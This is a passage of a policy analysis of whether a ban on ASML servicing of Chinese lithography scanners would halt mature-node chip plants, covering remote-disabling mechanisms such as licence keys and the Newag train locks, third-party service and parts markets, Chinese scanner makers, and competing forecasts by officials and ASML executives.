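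An accident at TSMC gives some idea of how much damage software can do. In August 2018 the company connected a new tool that carried a variant of the WannaCry virus, which spread through its network and stopped equipment at several plants. TSMC said it had restored about 80% of the affected tools within two days and the rest a day later. However, it had clean copies of its software and help from its suppliers, and a plant cut off from servicing might have neither.

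A licence key is a short piece of data that lets a machine use certain software. It typically lists the machine's serial number, the functions it unlocks and sometimes an end date. The maker signs this list with a secret number. The machine holds a matching public number, which lets it verify the signature but not create a new one. If the signature is valid, the serial number matches and any end date has not passed, the machine switches the functions on. The owner can read the key but cannot extend it without the maker's secret number.

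The machine checks the key itself, so disconnecting it from the network gives no protection. The maker only has to stop issuing new keys, and American export rules can require a licence for each renewal. The effect depends on how long each key lasts and what it unlocks. If a fleet used one-year keys with renewal dates spread evenly over the year, a twelfth of the machines would lose the function each month after a cut-off, and all of them would lose it within a year. Machines with permanent keys would keep the function.

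Losing an optional alignment feature might make little difference to a 90 nanometre line, but losing the basic control software would stop it. There is no public evidence that any DUV scanner needs an expiring key for basic operation. The Russian plants appear to have survived, which is mild evidence that the oldest scanners don't need one.

Withholding service can gradually disable a machine without a connection or hidden code, so isolating the machine cannot prevent it. Bloomberg's sources said, and Taipei Times (2024) also reported, that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The machines' tolerances help explain why. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) states that small deviations in alignment, temperature, vibration or contamination reduce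 the share of good chips from an EUV machine and can compromise the whole process.

DUV scanners at mature nodes need service too, but they would generally last longer without it than an EUV machine.

| Mechanism | Access the maker needs | Is an isolated plant exposed? | Known on mature-node DUV scanners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live command | A connection at the moment of use | No | No; remote diagnosis exists, but no known stop command |
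| Stop inside an update | One earlier installation | Yes, to software already installed | No |
| Expiring licence key | None after issuing the key | Yes | Keys exist for some functions, but none is known to stop the whole machine |
| Slow failure | None | Yes, unless it finds other parts and skills | Yes, over months or years |

An EUV machine would soon fail without servicing from ASML, so a remote switch would stop it only a fairly short time earlier. An old dry scanner could otherwise keep running for years. A switch would therefore add most to a government's leverage over mature plants, but there is no public evidence that their machines have one.

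A servicing ban would also hinder remote disabling. The MATCH Act counts remote diagnosis and software updates as servicing, so ASML would need a licence to use the channels through which it might send a shutdown command. Fouquet has warned that ASML would lose control over machines it has already sold if it stopped servicing them, according to 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026). That is true of live commands and updates, but keys with an expiry date and shutdown mechanisms already installed would still work after servicing ended.

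### The locks in Polish trains

A railway case shows that a manufacturer can hide such a lock and that owners can find it. In 2022 a regional operator, Koleje Dolnośląskie, sent some of its Impuls electric trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag, for a scheduled overhaul. The work went to SPS, an independent workshop that had won it in competition with Newag. SPS followed the manual, but afterwards the trains would not move, and their computers reported no fault that explained why.

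SPS hired Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the control software, and the group presented its findings publicly in December 2023. Some trains contained the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors, and the software would immobilise a train that had spent long enough at one of them. Other versions were triggered by a replaced component or a date. The researchers found some kind of lock in most of the roughly 30 trains whose software they examined, and these trains belonged to several operators.

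Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that outsiders had tampered with the software, and sued the researchers and the workshop. The code, whoever wrote it, had been in passenger trains for some time before it was discovered.

Each lock was a condition stored in the train's own computer, as a stop hidden in an update would be. It needed no outside command, so disconnecting the train from a network would not have prevented it. The locks also looked like ordinary breakdowns. Without the independent workshop, the operator might have sent the trains back to Newag and never learned the cause.

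A small workshop and a few specialists found the locks in Newag's trains within months. A scanner's software is much larger than a train's and would take longer to search, but Chinese chipmakers and their government could assign far more people to the search, and they have hundreds of machines to study.

No Chinese company has publicly reported a hidden lock in an ASML scanner, which is weak evidence that none exists. Plants that still buy service from ASML would hesitate to reverse-engineer its software, and one that found a lock might prefer to keep quiet and prepare for it. A lock triggered by a particular date or event could also go unnoticed in normal use, as Newag's did.

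### What buyers would do after a shutdown

A remote shutdown would probably surprise a maker's customers only once. If ASML stopped a Chinese plant's scanners, other Chinese plants would disconnect theirs, refuse updates and watch every engineer who came near a control computer. ASML would then lose much of the data and access that a government would need for oversight. The shutdown might also be brief if the owner could restore an earlier version of the software.

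The effect would extend beyond China. Buyers elsewhere could demand permanent keys, the right to run machines offline and independent inspection of the code. They would have security reasons as well as political ones, because an attacker could learn to trigger the switch. Even a false alarm would be expensive. After one confirmed case, customers might suspect sabotage whenever a machine failed without an obvious cause.

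Mature plants may be more easily deterred by a remote disabling capability than ASML's EUV customers were. Chipmakers kept buying from ASML after Bloomberg reported that its EUV machines could be disabled remotely, and the company's sales have grown since, so the report evidently didn't scare customers away. But ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and TSMC had reason to see the switch as protection against an invader. A mature plant that fears becoming the target has no such reason, and it can buy dry and i-line scanners from Nikon or Canon or keep using the ones it has.

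Buyers' reactions would also depend on the reason for a shutdown. Many might accept one that kept machines out of an invading army's hands, but they would find it harder to accept one at a plant that had bought its scanners legally and was making car chips, because any customer could be targeted in a later trade dispute.

Publicity is also a problem when remote disabling is aimed at plants in China. heise online read the Bloomberg story as a warning to China, and a warning only works if its target hears it. Knowing about a switch in TSMC's machines doesn't help China much, because it cannot modify them before an invasion. But operators of Chinese plants who hear the same warning can start preparing their own scanners at once.

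A licence with an openly agreed end date would damage trust less than a hidden switch, since the buyer would know the terms before paying. It could work for new machines if buyers accepted it. But most scanners on mature lines are already installed, and their owners have little reason to agree to an end date unless they get something in return, such as guaranteed service.

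## Market evidence: who could replace the manufacturer's service

A plant that loses its scanner maker's support has to find replacement parts and engineers who can diagnose and calibrate the machines. Owners of the oldest machines can already buy some parts and engineering support from other firms. There is less evidence for immersion scanners, and it consists mostly of press reports about improvised upgrades in Chinese plants and a handful of Chinese-built machines still in testing.

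### One laboratory's search for another supplier

In October 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought a company to service one machine in its Maryland laboratory, a PAS 5500/275D i-line stepper. A stepper is an older kind of lithography machine that exposes a whole field at once instead of sweeping a slit of light across it.

NIST's *Annual Preventive Maintenance for ASML PAS 5500/275D Stepper* (2021) required the contractor to have at least two engineers with full ASML training and three years' experience with that model, along with any special tools needed for the work. The engineers had to visit every quarter, install software updates and arrive within one business day of an emergency call. The contractor also had to stock the parts that fail most often and use only original parts.

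Two months later NIST said it intended to give the contract to ASML without competition. According to NIST's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* (2021), only ASML could provide the expertise and parts, and it does not license anyone else to sell its parts or software. In a later notice for the same stepper, *ASML Service Contract*, NIST looked for other suppliers again and planned to return to ASML if none came forward.

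ASML apparently had no full-service rival in the United States, even for one of its simpler machines. But NIST required original parts and ASML-trained engineers, which made that result likely, since a contractor bound by those terms can hardly be independent of ASML. A plant under a servicing ban would settle for used parts and engineers who had learned on the job. A plant with dozens of scanners can also afford its own repair team, which makes little sense for a laboratory with one scanner.

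### Plants' own engineers and former vendor staff

Owners of old machines already do some of the work. ASML advertised on The Muse for an engineer to help customers replace parts on PAS machines, usually remotely and occasionally on site, and to support training classes. If ASML stopped servicing the machines, these customers would lose that help but keep what they had learned.

Circuit board repair is the easiest part of the service to copy. In 2023 ASML bought EO Technical Solutions, a small American company that repairs parts for the PAS series and the later XT series, which includes both dry and immersion models. ASML's job posting *Electronics Repair Technician EOT* offers $51,000 to $68,000 a year for a technician there who traces faults with a multimeter and an oscilloscope and solders in new components. Many electronics workers can do this. An outsider would find it harder to reconstruct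 the schematics and repair instructions that the technician works from.

For immersion scanners, the main evidence is a Financial Times report from December 2025. Tom's Hardware's summary of it, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, says that plants including SMIC's had spent the past year fitting different wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems to ASML's NXT machines. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. Fudzilla adds that ASML is allowed to maintain these machines but not to improve their overlay or raise their output by more than 1%, which explains why the plants did not use ASML for the upgrades.

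If the report is right, people outside ASML have replaced and calibrated wafer stages on immersion machines, one of the hardest jobs a cut-off plant would face. Nobody has published how many machines they changed, what overlay they achieved or how long the machines ran afterwards. It is also unclear which plants got the full set of upgrades. ASML was still allowed to maintain the fleet, so the independent engineers have not yet had to keep it running alone.

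TrendForce relayed a story that an ASML machine was damaged during dismantling and the Chinese engineers had to ask ASML for help. Asia Times noted that no other source could verify it. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence about repair, because dismantling a machine to copy it is a different job from swapping a module.

Replacing ASML's service in China would take a large but attainable number of people. More than 5,000 ASML machines were in use worldwide at the end of 2022 (Powers 2023, *Revitalization through refurbishment*), and the company has about 10,000 support staff, or roughly two per machine. At that ratio, China's 343 known immersion scanners would need about 700 people. Keeping them running would probably take fewer, because ASML's staff also install upgrades and maintain EUV machines, which need far more attention.

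China already has some of the engineers it would need to service ASML's machines. ASML employs Chinese engineers, and if it had to stop servicing Chinese plants, those plants would be the obvious places for them to work. Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei was recruiting from ASML for its research centre in Shanghai. But a field engineer who can follow ASML's procedures may be stuck when they don't cover a fault, and could no longer pass the problem to a specialist in the Netherlands.

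### Independent service and refurbishing firms

ASML has voluntarily given up part of this business. In May 2015 Boston Semi Equipment (2015) announced that it had become the exclusive authorised source of spare parts for the PAS 2500 and PAS 5000, the generations before the PAS 5500, and would sell the parts worldwide from a warehouse in Arizona. The arrangement shows that an independent firm can run a parts supply for ASML machines, though ASML approved this one and could presumably attach conditions to it.

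Other firms service lithography machines without the manufacturer. GCE offers maintenance and repair for Canon's FPA-3000 steppers, a series from the 1990s. Its engineers start with remote diagnosis, check the calibration and error logs, and visit only if that fails. They will also convert a machine to another wafer size or to materials such as silicon carbide, which is used in power chips. These are the firm's own claims, and its website has placeholders for some photos, but the service is plausible for machines of that age. Nikon's *Refurbished Equipment* warns customers about used machines that outsiders have stored badly or have installed. Nikon has an interest in saying so, but the warning suggests that such installers exist.

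China also has firms of this kind. Global Info Research's *Global Semiconductor Lithography Systems Refurbishment Market 2026* (2026) names SGSSEMI, Shanghai Lieth, Shanghai Nanpre, HF Kysemi and Shanghai Vastity alongside ASML, Nikon and Canon. It values the world market at $1.577 billion in 2025, which looks too high. Powers reports that ASML refurbishes about 30 machines in a typical year. If ASML had half the market, each machine would have to bring in about $26 million, an implausible price for an old stepper. The list of names is more useful than the total, but it doesn't show how well each company can calibrate a scanner.

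There seems to be no comparable public offer to maintain immersion scanners. The engineers in the Financial Times report may work for firms that do this maintenance, but such firms have good reasons not to advertise.

### Used machines and parts

The used market supplies both replacement scanners and spare modules. According to Powers, ASML says about 95% of its PAS 5500 machines, or roughly 1,800, are still in use. This suggests that old scanners can last for decades, at least with the manufacturer's support. It also implies that owners have retired only about 95 of these machines, so few are available to strip for parts. ASML competes for them because it buys back old models to reuse their modules.

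ASML still sells refurbished i-line and 248 nanometre PAS machines, including the model in NIST's laboratory. Its factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands take each machine apart, repair the modules and rebuild it to its original specification, with a new warranty. ASML has also begun refurbishing XT and NXT scanners. A servicing ban might therefore make some of the best used machines unavailable, depending on whether it also covered dry and i-line equipment.

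Chipmakers and dealers also sell machines, in varying condition. The German chipmaker Infineon's listing *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm* offers a dry 193 nanometre scanner from the early 2000s on which only one of the two wafer stages works. Having two stages lets the machine measure one wafer while it exposes another. A plant could try to repair the scanner, or use its laser, lens and working stage as spare parts for similar machines.

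Immersion scanners also reach this market. Moov's dealer listing, *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi*, describes a complete machine with a resolution of 38 nanometres. Its overlay is 4 nanometres when the same scanner prints both layers and 7 nanometres when two different scanners do. Either would be good enough for a 28 nanometre process by the rule of thumb used earlier. The seller also states that the hard disk is included, which matters because a buyer without ASML's help may have no other way to get the machine's software and settings.

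Chinese plants already have a reason to look for other suppliers. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most machines in China but not with controlled spare parts of American origin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML equipment for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. If service stopped, they could delay expansion and use the new machines as spares, which would help them far more than buying worn parts from dealers.

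### Nikon and Canon

Neither Canon nor Nikon offers to repair ASML's machines, as far as is publicly known, but both can service their own machines and sell replacements. Canon sells refurbished Canon equipment and also refurbishes machines that customers already own. Nikon sells used steppers and scanners with its own support.

For an i-line or 248 nanometre layer, a plant could replace a failed ASML machine with a Nikon or Canon one. It would have to adjust its process and match the new lens to the distortions of its other machines, but the tolerances at these nodes are loose enough to make that manageable. For immersion layers, Nikon is the only alternative, and it sells very few machines. According to Tom's Hardware, it sold 11 argon fluoride immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. Its new prototype is due at a major chipmaker by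 2027.

All this assumes that Japan does not join the servicing ban.

### Chinese lasers, lenses and other parts

According to TNW, a DUV scanner has roughly a dozen main groups of components, and China lags in two of them, the light source and the optics. The light source is the more urgent problem for a plant without service because the laser's chambers wear out quickly.

Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for argon fluoride lasers. Beijing RSLaser, the main Chinese contender, shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's 193 nanometre prototype fires 4,000 pulses a second and is meant for machines making 90 and 65 nanometre chips.

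On paper, that pulse rate matches the lasers in many older dry scanners but is well below what an immersion machine needs. RSLaser has supplied light sources for SMEE's older machines, and Chinese media report that it is working on one for a 28 nanometre scanner. But nobody seems to have published how long its chambers last, or shown one of its lasers working in an ASML scanner, whose software is designed for a laser that responds in a particular way. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at such high power is difficult.

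Optics are further behind. Two people told the Financial Times that the immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, uses projection lenses made by Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the newspaper that such lenses could be found second-hand in China. Each Chinese scanner built with a Zeiss lens uses up one that could have gone into an existing machine, so it adds little to the number of scanners China can keep running.

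Huawei is funding a possible replacement. In 2023, one of its investment funds paid about $15 million for 37% of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a maker of precision optics, a price that values the company at about $40 million. The Zeiss division that makes ASML's lenses had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024. Fujian Zhiqi is starting from a very small base, though it could still succeed because it needs far fewer lenses than ASML does.

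A servicing ban would expose this weakness less than a ban on new machines would, because working scanners rarely need a new lens, while every newly built scanner needs one.

There is less information about stages and sensors. The Financial Times report on upgrades describes some parts as coming from dismantled machines abroad and others as made by third-party suppliers, but summaries of it name no manufacturer. An engineer at the Chinese toolmaker Naura told Nikkei Asia that Chinese plants help local toolmakers by giving them settings and production data from their foreign machines. Executives also told the magazine that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment just to study how its components fit together.

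### Dry scanners from SMEE

A plant could also stop needing ASML by buying Chinese scanners. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been developing them for more than twenty years and has made the most progress with i-line machines, the simplest kind. CSIS puts its share of the world i-line market at about 4%.

SMEE's record with finer machines is mixed. James reports that the SSA600, a dry 193 nanometre scanner for 90 nanometre chips, was in mass production by May 2025. In another article, James concludes that the machine, first built as a prototype in 2011, never reached sustained commercial sales. Both could be true if SMEE builds a few for customers who have been told to buy Chinese equipment. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE machine still didn't work properly a year after it arrived at a chip plant. This is a single anecdote about an unspecified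 model, but it shows why deliveries alone are weak evidence that the machines work in production.

In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner that uses 248 nanometre light, with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres. The best machines of this type have a resolution close to 67 nanometres. SMEE's scanner would still suit many power and industrial chips, and if it works as specified, it could take over some layers at around the 130 nanometre node.

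James also cites a Chinese industry association's figure that domestic suppliers met 18% of the country's lithography needs in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Dohmen and Feldgoise's finding that Chinese makers had 0.2% of world lithography sales. China took a third of ASML's system sales that year, so 18% of Chinese spending would be several per cent of the world total. The association may be counting machines instead of money, and much of its 18% is equipment for packaging finished chips, which a plant cannot use to print transistors.

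### The immersion machine of 2026

SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nanometre chips, the SSA800, in 2023 but never deployed it. The current effort grew out of a different machine, an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng that SMIC was testing in September 2025, according to van Gerven (2025), *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*. Most of its parts were Chinese, but some came from abroad. The Financial Times compared it with an ASML design from 2008.

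On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two sources, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day Reuters, citing one source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), describes a state-owned firm with no website that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

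"Mass production" is therefore an overstatement. Accounts also disagree about how many machines exist. Reuters wrote that the first ones would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered five. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng expected to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. The two companies share an address, and it is unclear whether they are still separate or whether the 12 machines include Aishengna's five.

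The table separates what these companies have delivered from what plants have tested and what they use for production.

| Chinese scanner | Delivered | Tested in a plant | Used for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE i-line | Yes | Yes | Probably, on older lines |
| SMEE SSA600 (dry 193 nm) | Apparently some | Probably, with no published results | Accounts conflict |
| SMEE 248 nm (110 nm resolution) | Ordered in December 2025 | No known test | No |
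| SMEE SSA800 (immersion) | No | No | No |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna immersion | A few; the number is disputed | At SMIC since 2025, and on Huawei's own lines | No, plants still rely on ASML |

Moving from a test to production is a large step. JP Morgan Chase analysts, quoted by The Straits Times, said a production machine has to maintain its yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. No one has published any of these figures for the Aishengna machine. TrendForce, in *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026), also sees no near-term threat to ASML.

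ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, so five Chinese machines equal less than 4% of its yearly output. That comparison matters more to investors than to a government considering a servicing ban, because the ban's effect depends on how the Chinese machines compare with the fleet they would have to replace.

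If Aishengna delivers 25 machines by the end of 2027, they will equal about 7% of China's 343 immersion scanners. If it delivers 12 machines in 2026 instead of five, the share will be 9%. At 20 machines a year, replacing the whole fleet would take 17 years.

Aishengna would only have to replace machines as they stop. In the fleet model above, if owners share parts perfectly, about 33 of the 343 scanners stop in the first year after the spares run out. Twenty new machines a year would make up for about 60% of that loss if each did as much work as the ASML machine it replaced. If owners did not share parts, about 135 scanners would stop in that year, and 20 new ones would make up for little of the loss. These figures are optimistic about Aishengna, because its output target depends on parts it doesn't yet have. James reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supplier delays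 are limiting production to about five machines in 2026.

### Which needs have no known substitute

The table lists the most likely substitute for each thing a plant would need if it lost access to ASML but Japan still allowed sales.

| Need | i-line | 248 nm and dry 193 nm | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Own staff, independent firms | Own staff, former vendor staff, some independent firms | Former vendor staff, not yet tested without ASML |
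| Circuit boards and small parts | Repair shops, used parts | Repair shops, used parts | Used parts, some third-party suppliers |
| Wafer stage | Used machines | Used machines | Used parts, with no published results |
| Light source | Ordinary lamps | Gigaphoton, perhaps later RSLaser | Gigaphoton |
| Projection lens | Used machines | Used machines | Used machines, in short supply |
| Software updates and expert diagnosis | None known | None known | None known |
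| New or refurbished scanner | Nikon, Canon, SMEE | Nikon; Canon for 248 nm; SMEE unproven | Nikon in small numbers; Aishengna in testing |

The most serious gap is the immersion laser. No Chinese company is known to have a replacement for the chambers that Cymer and Gigaphoton supply. If both companies stopped supplying them, a busy fleet would be affected within about a year unless its owners had stockpiled chambers. New projection lenses have no substitute either, but few plants would need one soon. Software updates and expert diagnosis are a less serious gap than the laser but a more serious one than the lenses. Old machines can run for years on the software they have, but without ASML's specialists some faults will take much longer to find, and a few may never be fixed.

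Plants already depend little on the manufacturer at 350 nanometres and older, where i-line machines print every layer. These plants can use ordinary lamps, buy machines from three foreign makers and at least one Chinese maker, and have their own staff do much of the work. From 250 to 65 nanometres, the dependence is largely on lasers, and it will weaken further if RSLaser's products prove reliable. At 45 to 28 nanometres, dependence is still strong because these lines need immersion scanners for their finest layers.

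Japan matters at least as much as the Netherlands in all but the oldest of these cases. Gigaphoton, Nikon, Canon and the makers of many parts in Aishengna's scanner are Japanese. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, had 89% of the world market in 2022 for the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Netherlands banned servicing and Japan did not, Chinese plants would still have a second source of lasers and, for many mature layers, of whole machines.

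## Forecasts and testimony: what a servicing ban would do

No government has cut off service to a scanner fleet as large and busy as China's, so every claim about a ban's effects is a forecast. Most forecasters also want a particular decision. American supporters of a ban expect it to reduce China's output of AI chips, while ASML, which would lose the business, expects Chinese plants to keep running without its service. Both forecasts are about immersion scanners, and nobody seems to have published one for plants that run only dry or i-line machines.

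### Would the machines stop?

Supporters of a ban point to the 343 immersion scanners China already has, which equal nearly four years of purchases at the 2024 rate. Fedasiuk and Torres argue in their American Enterprise Institute report that this fleet could run indefinitely if service continues, which would undermine every other restriction they propose. They want the United States and its allies to stop servicing any machine that can make near-frontier chips through repeated patterning, whoever owns it. If the Dutch government refused, Washington could restrict the American parts and software that ASML uses in repairs.

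Under that proposal, dry scanners would probably continue to receive servicing, but a 28 nanometre line using an NXT:1980i would lose it, even if the line made only car chips.

The House China committee also makes an argument about enforcement. Its chair, John Moolenaar, and House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast led a group of lawmakers who wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce asking for countrywide limits on key tools, their components and servicing. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. lawmakers push to close export control on chipmaking tools*, the lawmakers consider gaps in company-based lists hard to close once a machine has crossed the border. This is a good argument for controlling service in particular, because a seller has no say over where a scanner goes after delivery, but the scanner will need parts for decades.

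The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to deny China both advanced chips and the means to make them, and its first recommendation is to align Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones. The House created the committee to deal with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, so it has little reason to dwell on what a ban would cost chip buyers. Fedasiuk and Torres have no obvious commercial stake, but they are defending a policy they recommended.

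The figures in their report create a problem for the forecast. They put Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and say that yields on SMIC's 5 nanometre process can be as low as 20%. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large dies and only 16 of them work. Huawei then needs 100,000 wafers. By their account a 7 nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need up to four exposures each. Even if every exposure used an immersion scanner, that would be about

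80 + (12 × 3) = 116 passes per wafer

or 11.6 million passes a year. At their theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes per machine, five scanners could do the work. At half that speed, it would take ten.

China has 343 immersion scanners. The die count is an assumption, Huawei will want more chips in later years, and phone processors and memory also need these scanners. Even so, a ban could stop most of the fleet without keeping AI chip production below this target, provided the owners saved the best machines and spare parts for AI chips. A government that can direct parts to its priorities would take them from car-chip lines first. A ban designed to stop advanced chips could therefore do much of its early damage to production at 28 and 45 nanometres.

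### Would someone else take over?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave the opposite forecast in November 2026, on stage with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the news organisation Semafor. 观察者网's *光刻机巨头* (2026) reports that Fouquet guaranteed somebody would continue the work under another brand as soon as ASML stopped servicing Chinese plants. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, and that the plants using their machines had kept running without the makers' service.

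That precedent is real if he meant companies such as Lam at YMTC, but it concerns etching and deposition, not lithography. Given the gaps in laser and software supply, "at once" is believable for an old dry scanner but optimistic for an immersion one.

Fouquet also argues that ASML would lose control of its machines. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) adds that Chinese plants would keep their new repair skills even if a later government lifted the ban. This is a strong reason for caution, because customers who no longer need ASML's service may not come back for it, even though an export licence is easy to restore.

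ASML has a lot of money at stake. *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that the company's sales in China rose by 109% in a single quarter. If China's share of installed-base sales matched its expected 20% share of total sales, Chinese customers would have paid ASML about €660 million for that part of its business in the third quarter of 2026. The real figure is probably lower, because EUV machines need the most service and China has no EUV machines.

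Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, would have reason to make this forecast whether or not he believed it. If other firms can replace ASML's engineers, a ban would cost the company money without stopping the machines. If they can't, the ban would work, but he would be unlikely to tell an American official that. His testimony is therefore weak evidence about how long the machines would run. It is better evidence about what ASML can see in Chinese plants, which he knows directly.

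### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang. Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) reports that Fouquet made a similar argument in May. In November, 凤凰网 reports, he compared export controls to leaving people in a desert and said they would plant their own garden if you also cut off their food. Dassen was speaking about the whole bill, which restricts sales as well as service, so his forecast doesn't show how much a servicing ban alone would speed up China's development.

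Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, published by the national security site Lawfare, argues nearly the reverse. Chiu, who has no evident commercial interest in the answer, accepts that Chinese immersion scanners are not ready for production but argues that American and allied servicing is helping them get there. He also thinks existing American export rules offer a response.

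Service could plausibly have this effect. A toolmaker has to prove a new scanner in a working plant, where trusted machines print all but one or two layers and provide a standard for comparison. If ASML keeps those machines running, it helps maintain a test site for its future competitor. American rules already require licences for many items that would support the development of chipmaking equipment in China, and officials could try to apply them to plants that test Chinese scanners. This would be much narrower than a general ban, and an ordinary mature-node plant could keep its service by staying out of the trials.

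Chiu and Dassen could both be right, because a ban would deprive Chinese toolmakers of a good place to test their machines but give them captive customers. The net effect depends on which they need more.

### Starting substitution or hastening it

China's effort to build scanners is about two decades old, so a servicing ban cannot start it. Beijing's 2006 long-term science and technology plan identified lithography as a strategic technology, according to CSIS's assessment of Chinese lithography. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, had a technical roadmap with dated targets. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, these included a 50% local share of 90 nanometre lithography machines before 2020, domestic immersion machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030.

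China missed its deadline for an immersion machine and, judging by SMEE's sales record, its deadline for a 90 nanometre machine too. It wanted these machines long before Washington tried to withhold them, but that wasn't enough to produce them. This counts against the simple claims that controls created the Chinese lithography industry and that more pressure will make it succeed.

It is harder to tell whether pressure speeds up the work. China's third state chip fund gave priority to chipmaking equipment after the United States tightened its controls, according to CSIS. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype. CNAS pointed out that even by that account the machine would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest. Blocking all EUV sales apparently did not prevent a prototype,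 and may have encouraged one, but after many years China still has not produced an EUV machine that a chip plant can use.

The best evidence for Dassen's argument is what Chinese chip plants buy. The state wants them to buy Chinese scanners, yet they have bought ASML's whenever they could. Fouquet expects new Chinese plants to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Some of the latest orders may be stockpiling ahead of the MATCH Act, but plants confident in Chinese scanners would have less reason to stockpile foreign ones. A ban would force these plants to use an unreliable Chinese scanner and help its maker fix it.

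However, customers cannot shorten every step. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) used ASML's history to estimate when China might produce immersion scanners on a commercial scale. They start with an estimate of the mid-2030s, adjust for factors such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's designs, and say that any date in the 2020s needs strong justification. If lenses and lasers take years to perfect regardless of demand, extra orders will bring the date forward only a little.

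The fleet model described earlier helps show when this would matter. Suppose a ban takes effect in 2027 and brings commercial Chinese scanners forward from 2035 to 2032. If plants don't share parts, the fleet falls to 60% of its size around 2030, two years before the Chinese scanners arrive. If they share perfectly, it doesn't fall that far until 2034, when Chinese scanners are already replacing the lost machines. A shortage of laser chambers would bring the decline forward to 2028 or 2029, but only if Japan also cut off Gigaphoton's supply.

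Chinese firms have begun repairing scanners, which is easier than building them, so Fouquet's forecast about service is more plausible than Dassen's about new machines. A ban would speed up the kinds of repair that local engineers already attempt, and might prompt others that nobody now has a reason to attempt, such as writing corrections for ASML's software.

The two camps agree more than their current arguments suggest. Fedasiuk and Torres (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, 2026) write that controls have slowed China's chip ambitions. According to Sterling (*ASML CEO*, 2024), Fouquet argued in September 2024 that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese advances in chipmaking. That is compatible with what he says now, since a control can slow chip production while encouraging work on tools. But it means he can't treat faster tool development as proof that controls fail.

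The remaining disagreement is largely about time. @lithos_graphein, who opposes a ban, describes a belief in Washington that artificial general intelligence is close, that the West must have it first, and that the West could sacrifice important technology to get it. Someone who thinks the next three years will be decisive can accept a stronger Chinese lithography industry in the 2030s in exchange for fewer Chinese AI chips now. That reasoning does little to justify a ban aimed at mature lines, because such a ban would take longer to work and would stop chips that are much less useful for AI.

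### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects to American rules that bind Dutch companies, regardless of how a ban would affect scanners. Dutch officials would also have to enforce a ban that their parliament opposes. The American Enterprise Institute report concedes that its proposals would cause deep friction with the Netherlands and that allies could see them as overreach, but it says the alternative would be far worse.

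The Netherlands also has a commercial interest. *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in 2024 that he would weigh ASML's interests. The company has campaigned for support, and Fouquet has asked for more, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*. At the Semafor event, Fouquet also argued against the bill by recalling that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called existing controls basically sufficient.

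The Dutch decision in 2024 to require licenses for two older immersion models suggests that American pressure can succeed without ending cooperation. But that measure mostly concerned new exports. A servicing ban would force ASML to abandon contracts with customers to which it legally sold machines, so the Dutch government may be less willing to agree this time.

The table gives, for each forecast, an observation that would count heavily against it.

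| Forecast | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
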